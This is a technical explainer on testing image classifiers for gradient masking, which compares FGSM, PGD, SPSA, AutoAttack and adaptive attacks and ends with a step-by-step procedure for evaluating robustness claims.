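Whether the five signs appear depends on which attacks the evaluator compares. The first network shows none of them if the evaluator uses PGD as the white-box attack, because PGD beats both FGSM and SPSA, random sampling finds no adversarial examples that PGD misses, and FGSM lowers accuracy further with a larger budget. If FGSM is the only white-box attack, the second sign appears, because SPSA lowers accuracy to 2.0%.

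The second network also shows the fifth sign under FGSM, since its accuracy rises from 77.0% to 88.5% when the attack budget is increased. The larger step overshoots because the loss rises near the image and then falls.

Gomes proposed a large gap between the results of single-step and stronger attacks as a further sign of gradient masking. Both FGSM-trained networks have this gap. Undefended networks can have it too, so it is most informative when developers claim their network is robust.

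Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that a defence called Parametric Noise Injection passes the checklist but still masks its gradients. The defence adds random noise inside the network, at a strength learned during training. Its designers had reported none of the checklist's five signs.

Popovic and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255. Adding noise to the weights raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged 25 gradients at each step of the attack, which largely cancelled out the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the network was less robust with the noise than without it. They relied on the designers' checklist results instead of repeating those tests, but the 16-point fall is strong evidence that the noise was hiding adversarial examples.

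### More steps and more starting points

An attack that has not converged can become more successful if it runs for more steps. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise. They expect most white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255 to converge in under 1,000 steps, although some cases have required a million.

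Doubling the number of steps does not reveal that an attack is trapped, as PGD is when it starts from the original image on the one-pixel model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also found that PGD with a fixed step size usually stops improving after a few steps, often well below the highest loss that other attacks reach. An attack with 1,000 steps may therefore be barely stronger than one with 50.

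Starting from several random points helps the attack escape such traps. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten starts, and ten are almost always enough on the one-pixel model. But if each start has a 1% chance of success, ten starts succeed about 10% of the time, and the attacker needs 299 starts for a 95% chance.

Restarts add little when the gradients are informative. Wong and colleagues attacked their single-step-trained ImageNet network at 4/255 and measured 30.28% accuracy with one restart and 30.18% with ten. A large drop would have suggested that many attack runs were getting stuck.

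### Attacks that avoid the network's own gradients

A transfer attack uses gradients from another network, so masked gradients in the tested network don't weaken it in the same way. Tramèr and colleagues used transfer attacks to expose the masking in their ImageNet networks. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the gradients from a network as similar as possible to the tested one, such as the same architecture without the defence. They also suggest using a PGD-trained network or attacking several networks at once.

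For a model trained with single-step adversarial training, the evaluator should also craft iterative attacks on a second network, trained the same way from different initial weights, and test them on the model. Iterative attacks transferred much better between such networks than from ordinary networks.

Gradient-free attacks such as SPSA query the tested network directly, so small kinks in the loss near the image affect them less. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label, which makes it useful when the network returns rounded probabilities or none at all. These attacks can take more than 100,000 queries per image, and Carlini and colleagues note that they often fail against randomised networks.

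A gradient-free attack can greatly overestimate robustness. Against Adversarial Interpolation, PGD left accuracy at 73.5% and the gradient-free SPSA left it at 73.0%, but AutoAttack lowered it to 39.0%. Two attacks that both try to raise the usual training loss can fail for the same reason, even when only one uses gradients.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune each attack by hand. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

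| Attack | Goal | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raise the usual training loss | One run of 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD | Reach one of the nine likeliest wrong classes | Nine runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Find the shortest change that reaches one of those classes | Nine runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Cause an error by random search, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

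APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size so that it searches widely at first and then more closely around the best point it has found. Its first steps are twice the perturbation budget, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. It checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

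The second attack uses a different loss because cross-entropy can hide the gradient. Let $z_i$ be the network's score for class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

If the network is almost certain of the true class $y$, every other $p_i$ is close to zero, and so is the gradient. An attack that uses only the gradient's signs can still follow a tiny gradient, but not one that the computer has rounded to exactly zero.

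A network can cause this by multiplying all its scores by a large number, which changes none of its predictions. Croce and Hein reversed the effect in one published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing its scores by a constant. PGD then found many adversarial examples that it had missed.

Targeted APGD avoids the problem by raising

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)},$$

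where $t$ is the target class and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score. Multiplying every score by the same number changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. This matters because different attacks can fool the network on different images. Two attacks that each reduce accuracy to 50% could together reduce it to 0% if they succeed on different halves of the test set.

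Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks from published papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one network. The gap exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the exception, the figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original test had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent for defences by Pang et al. and Xiao et al., Adversarial Interpolation, and two adversarially trained networks. All perturbation budgets are about 8/255.

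| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang et al. | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao et al. | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
| PGD training | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Random-start FGSM training | 45.90 | 43.22 | 43.74 | 53.32 | 43.21 |

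On the first network, PGD with the usual loss missed nearly every adversarial example. On the second, FAB found none, and Square Attack did better than any gradient-based attack. On the two adversarially trained networks, the three gradient-based attacks gave results within three points of each other. Wong and colleagues' random-start FGSM network had low but consistent scores, which suggests that its robustness is real.

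Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test, not a final one. For randomised defences, they had to average over repeated runs of the network at each step and drop the FAB attack.

### A warning sign in robust networks

Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient-based attack in AutoAttack on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. All nine would be suspect by the second warning sign, including those trained on PGD examples.

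One of these networks had been trained for provable robustness, and exact bounds showed that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. Its accuracy was 94.88% under the best gradient-based attack and 93.96% under all four attacks together. The gradient-based attack therefore missed adversarial examples on between 0.9% and 1.6% of the images. The gap between the attacks correctly indicated masking, but the masking was slight and the network was very robust, so evaluators should report the size of a gap as well as its direction.

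MNIST may be unusual in this respect. Tramèr and colleagues note that rounding every pixel to black or white makes digit classifiers similarly robust without adversarial training. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so a network that learned something similar could be robust and still have poor gradients.

The gap was larger for single-step training. Wong and colleagues reported 88.77% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3, while Croce and Hein measured 82.93% with AutoAttack. The network Croce and Hein tested had a slightly different clean accuracy from the published one, so it may not be the same network. Still, the result suggests that the close match between PGD and exact verification at a budget of 0.1 did not extend to the full training budget.

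### When PGD misleads

A weak iterative attack can fail in the same way as FGSM. Pan used PGD with three steps of 2/255 to test a network during its collapse. Accuracy under this attack rose to 86%, while PGD-10 broke the network.

The path of the attack may explain this. Three steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 6/255. In another collapsed network, FGSM steps of 2/255 did a lot of damage but steps of 6/255 did little. Three-step PGD may therefore have passed through a region of misclassified points and ended outside it. Standard PGD returns its last point, whereas APGD keeps the point with the highest loss and would be more likely to find the error.

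PGD-10 can also overstate robustness. One of Pan's collapsed networks kept 43.2% accuracy on held-out images under PGD-10 but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between the training attack and PGD was 0.055, low enough to reveal the problem with the network's gradients. Pan suggests multiplying the PGD-10 score by this cosine when choosing checkpoints, which would have rejected that network.

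The cosine does not always help, because it also stayed high in the collapsed run that kept 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan believes this network had memorised the distribution of the held-out images. That is hard to establish from his figures, because he compares PGD-10 on held-out images with 50-step PGD on test images. Running both attacks on both sets would show whether the images or the number of steps caused the difference.

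This network's clean accuracy was another clue, and it took less compute to measure. It was 92.6%, while Pan's robust networks of the same design reached about 80%. A sudden rise in clean accuracy during adversarial training is a good reason to run a stronger attack.

PGD also failed to break some of the ImageNet networks that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained on images with added patterns, although AutoAttack broke them. PGD is still useful. On Pan's robust networks, FAB and Square Attack changed the final accuracy by at most 0.02 points after both versions of APGD had run. But an evaluator can recognise such a network only after running the stronger tests.

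### Attacks adapted to the defence

Any fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness specific to a new defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend asking why existing attacks might fail and then designing an attack that avoids those failures. They assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, just as cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the algorithm but not the key.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tests thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks. For each defence, the researchers first read its paper for reasons it might still be vulnerable, then looked for further ideas in its source code. Some of the defences failed in similar ways.

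The known failures of single-step training suggest several changes to the attack. The attacker can start from a point away from the original image, where training has had less opportunity to distort the gradient. It can also try several step lengths in case some overshoot, and keep the worst point along the path in case later steps leave a harmful region. If the network has random parts, the attacker needs to average gradients over repeated runs, as in the test of Parametric Noise Injection.

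The attack must also stay within the defence's stated threat model. Athalye and colleagues left ensemble adversarial training out of their white-box study because its designers had claimed only black-box security. Breaking a defence with a larger budget than that model allows may show that the defence has limited practical value, but it does not refute the original claim.

Carlini and colleagues called their recommendations a living document and expected the most common mistakes to change after 2019. They warned that an ineffective defence could pass every item on their checklist. Croce and Hein later found that researchers who tried to follow this advice could still evaluate their defences badly, partly because each attack needed tuning.

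### What exact verification adds

Exact verification is the only one of these tests that can prove an image has no adversarial example within the budget. It replaces the attack's upper bound on robust accuracy with the true value, or adds a lower bound if the solver cannot decide every image. For the certified MNIST network, the two bounds were only 0.64 points apart.

Such proofs are usually feasible only for small networks or those designed to be easy to verify. They also cover only the images the solver has checked. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof for a thousand test images guarantees nothing about the next image, although it gives a good statistical estimate if the test images are representative.

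### Strong attacks for testing, weak ones for training

Wong and colleagues concluded that defenders need strong attacks for testing but not for training. The evidence supports much of this claim. Their single-step-trained network kept 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best later methods come within about half a point of PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

But the claim depends on the setting. Many single-step methods fail at a perturbation size of 16/255 or on medical images, where training on multi-step attacks still works. Wong and colleagues' PGD-trained network was also more robust than their single-step one.

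Strong attacks are also useful during training, even if the network never trains on them. Wong and colleagues used five-step PGD to decide when to stop training, and Pan and Yao used PGD-10 to select checkpoints. Without such checks, plain FGSM training often ends with no robustness.

These checks take little computation. In Pan and Yao's protocol, an epoch of FGSM training computes about 98,000 gradients, two for each of 49,000 images. Running PGD-10 on the 1,000 held-out images adds about 10,000, whereas training on PGD-10 examples would take 539,000 per epoch. Defenders can often leave strong attacks out of the weight updates, but should still use them to monitor training.

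The final evaluation needs different attacks from those used to monitor training, and images that played no part in choosing the checkpoint. If a developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, the choice favours networks whose adversarial examples PGD-10 happens to miss.

### A test procedure

The following order puts the cheapest tests first, so an evaluator can stop as soon as one of them breaks the defence.

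1. State the budget, what the attacker knows, and the accuracy on clean images. Publish the code and the trained weights so that others can repeat the tests.
2. Run FGSM and 50-step PGD with ten random starts on the same images. Compare the gap with that of a PGD-trained network of the same design.
3. Double the number of PGD steps and try several step sizes. Investigate any setting that lowers accuracy noticeably.
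4. Plot accuracy against the budget until it reaches zero. Check that it never rises and that attacks without a limit always succeed.
5. Run all of AutoAttack. Report each part separately, along with the share of images that resist every part.
6. Transfer attacks from an ordinary network, a PGD-trained network, and a second network trained with the same defence.
7. Design an attack for the specific defence, and confirm that it works on a network known to be vulnerable.
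8. Where the network is small enough, verify a sample of images exactly at the full budget.
9. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report every run, because an average can hide a collapse.
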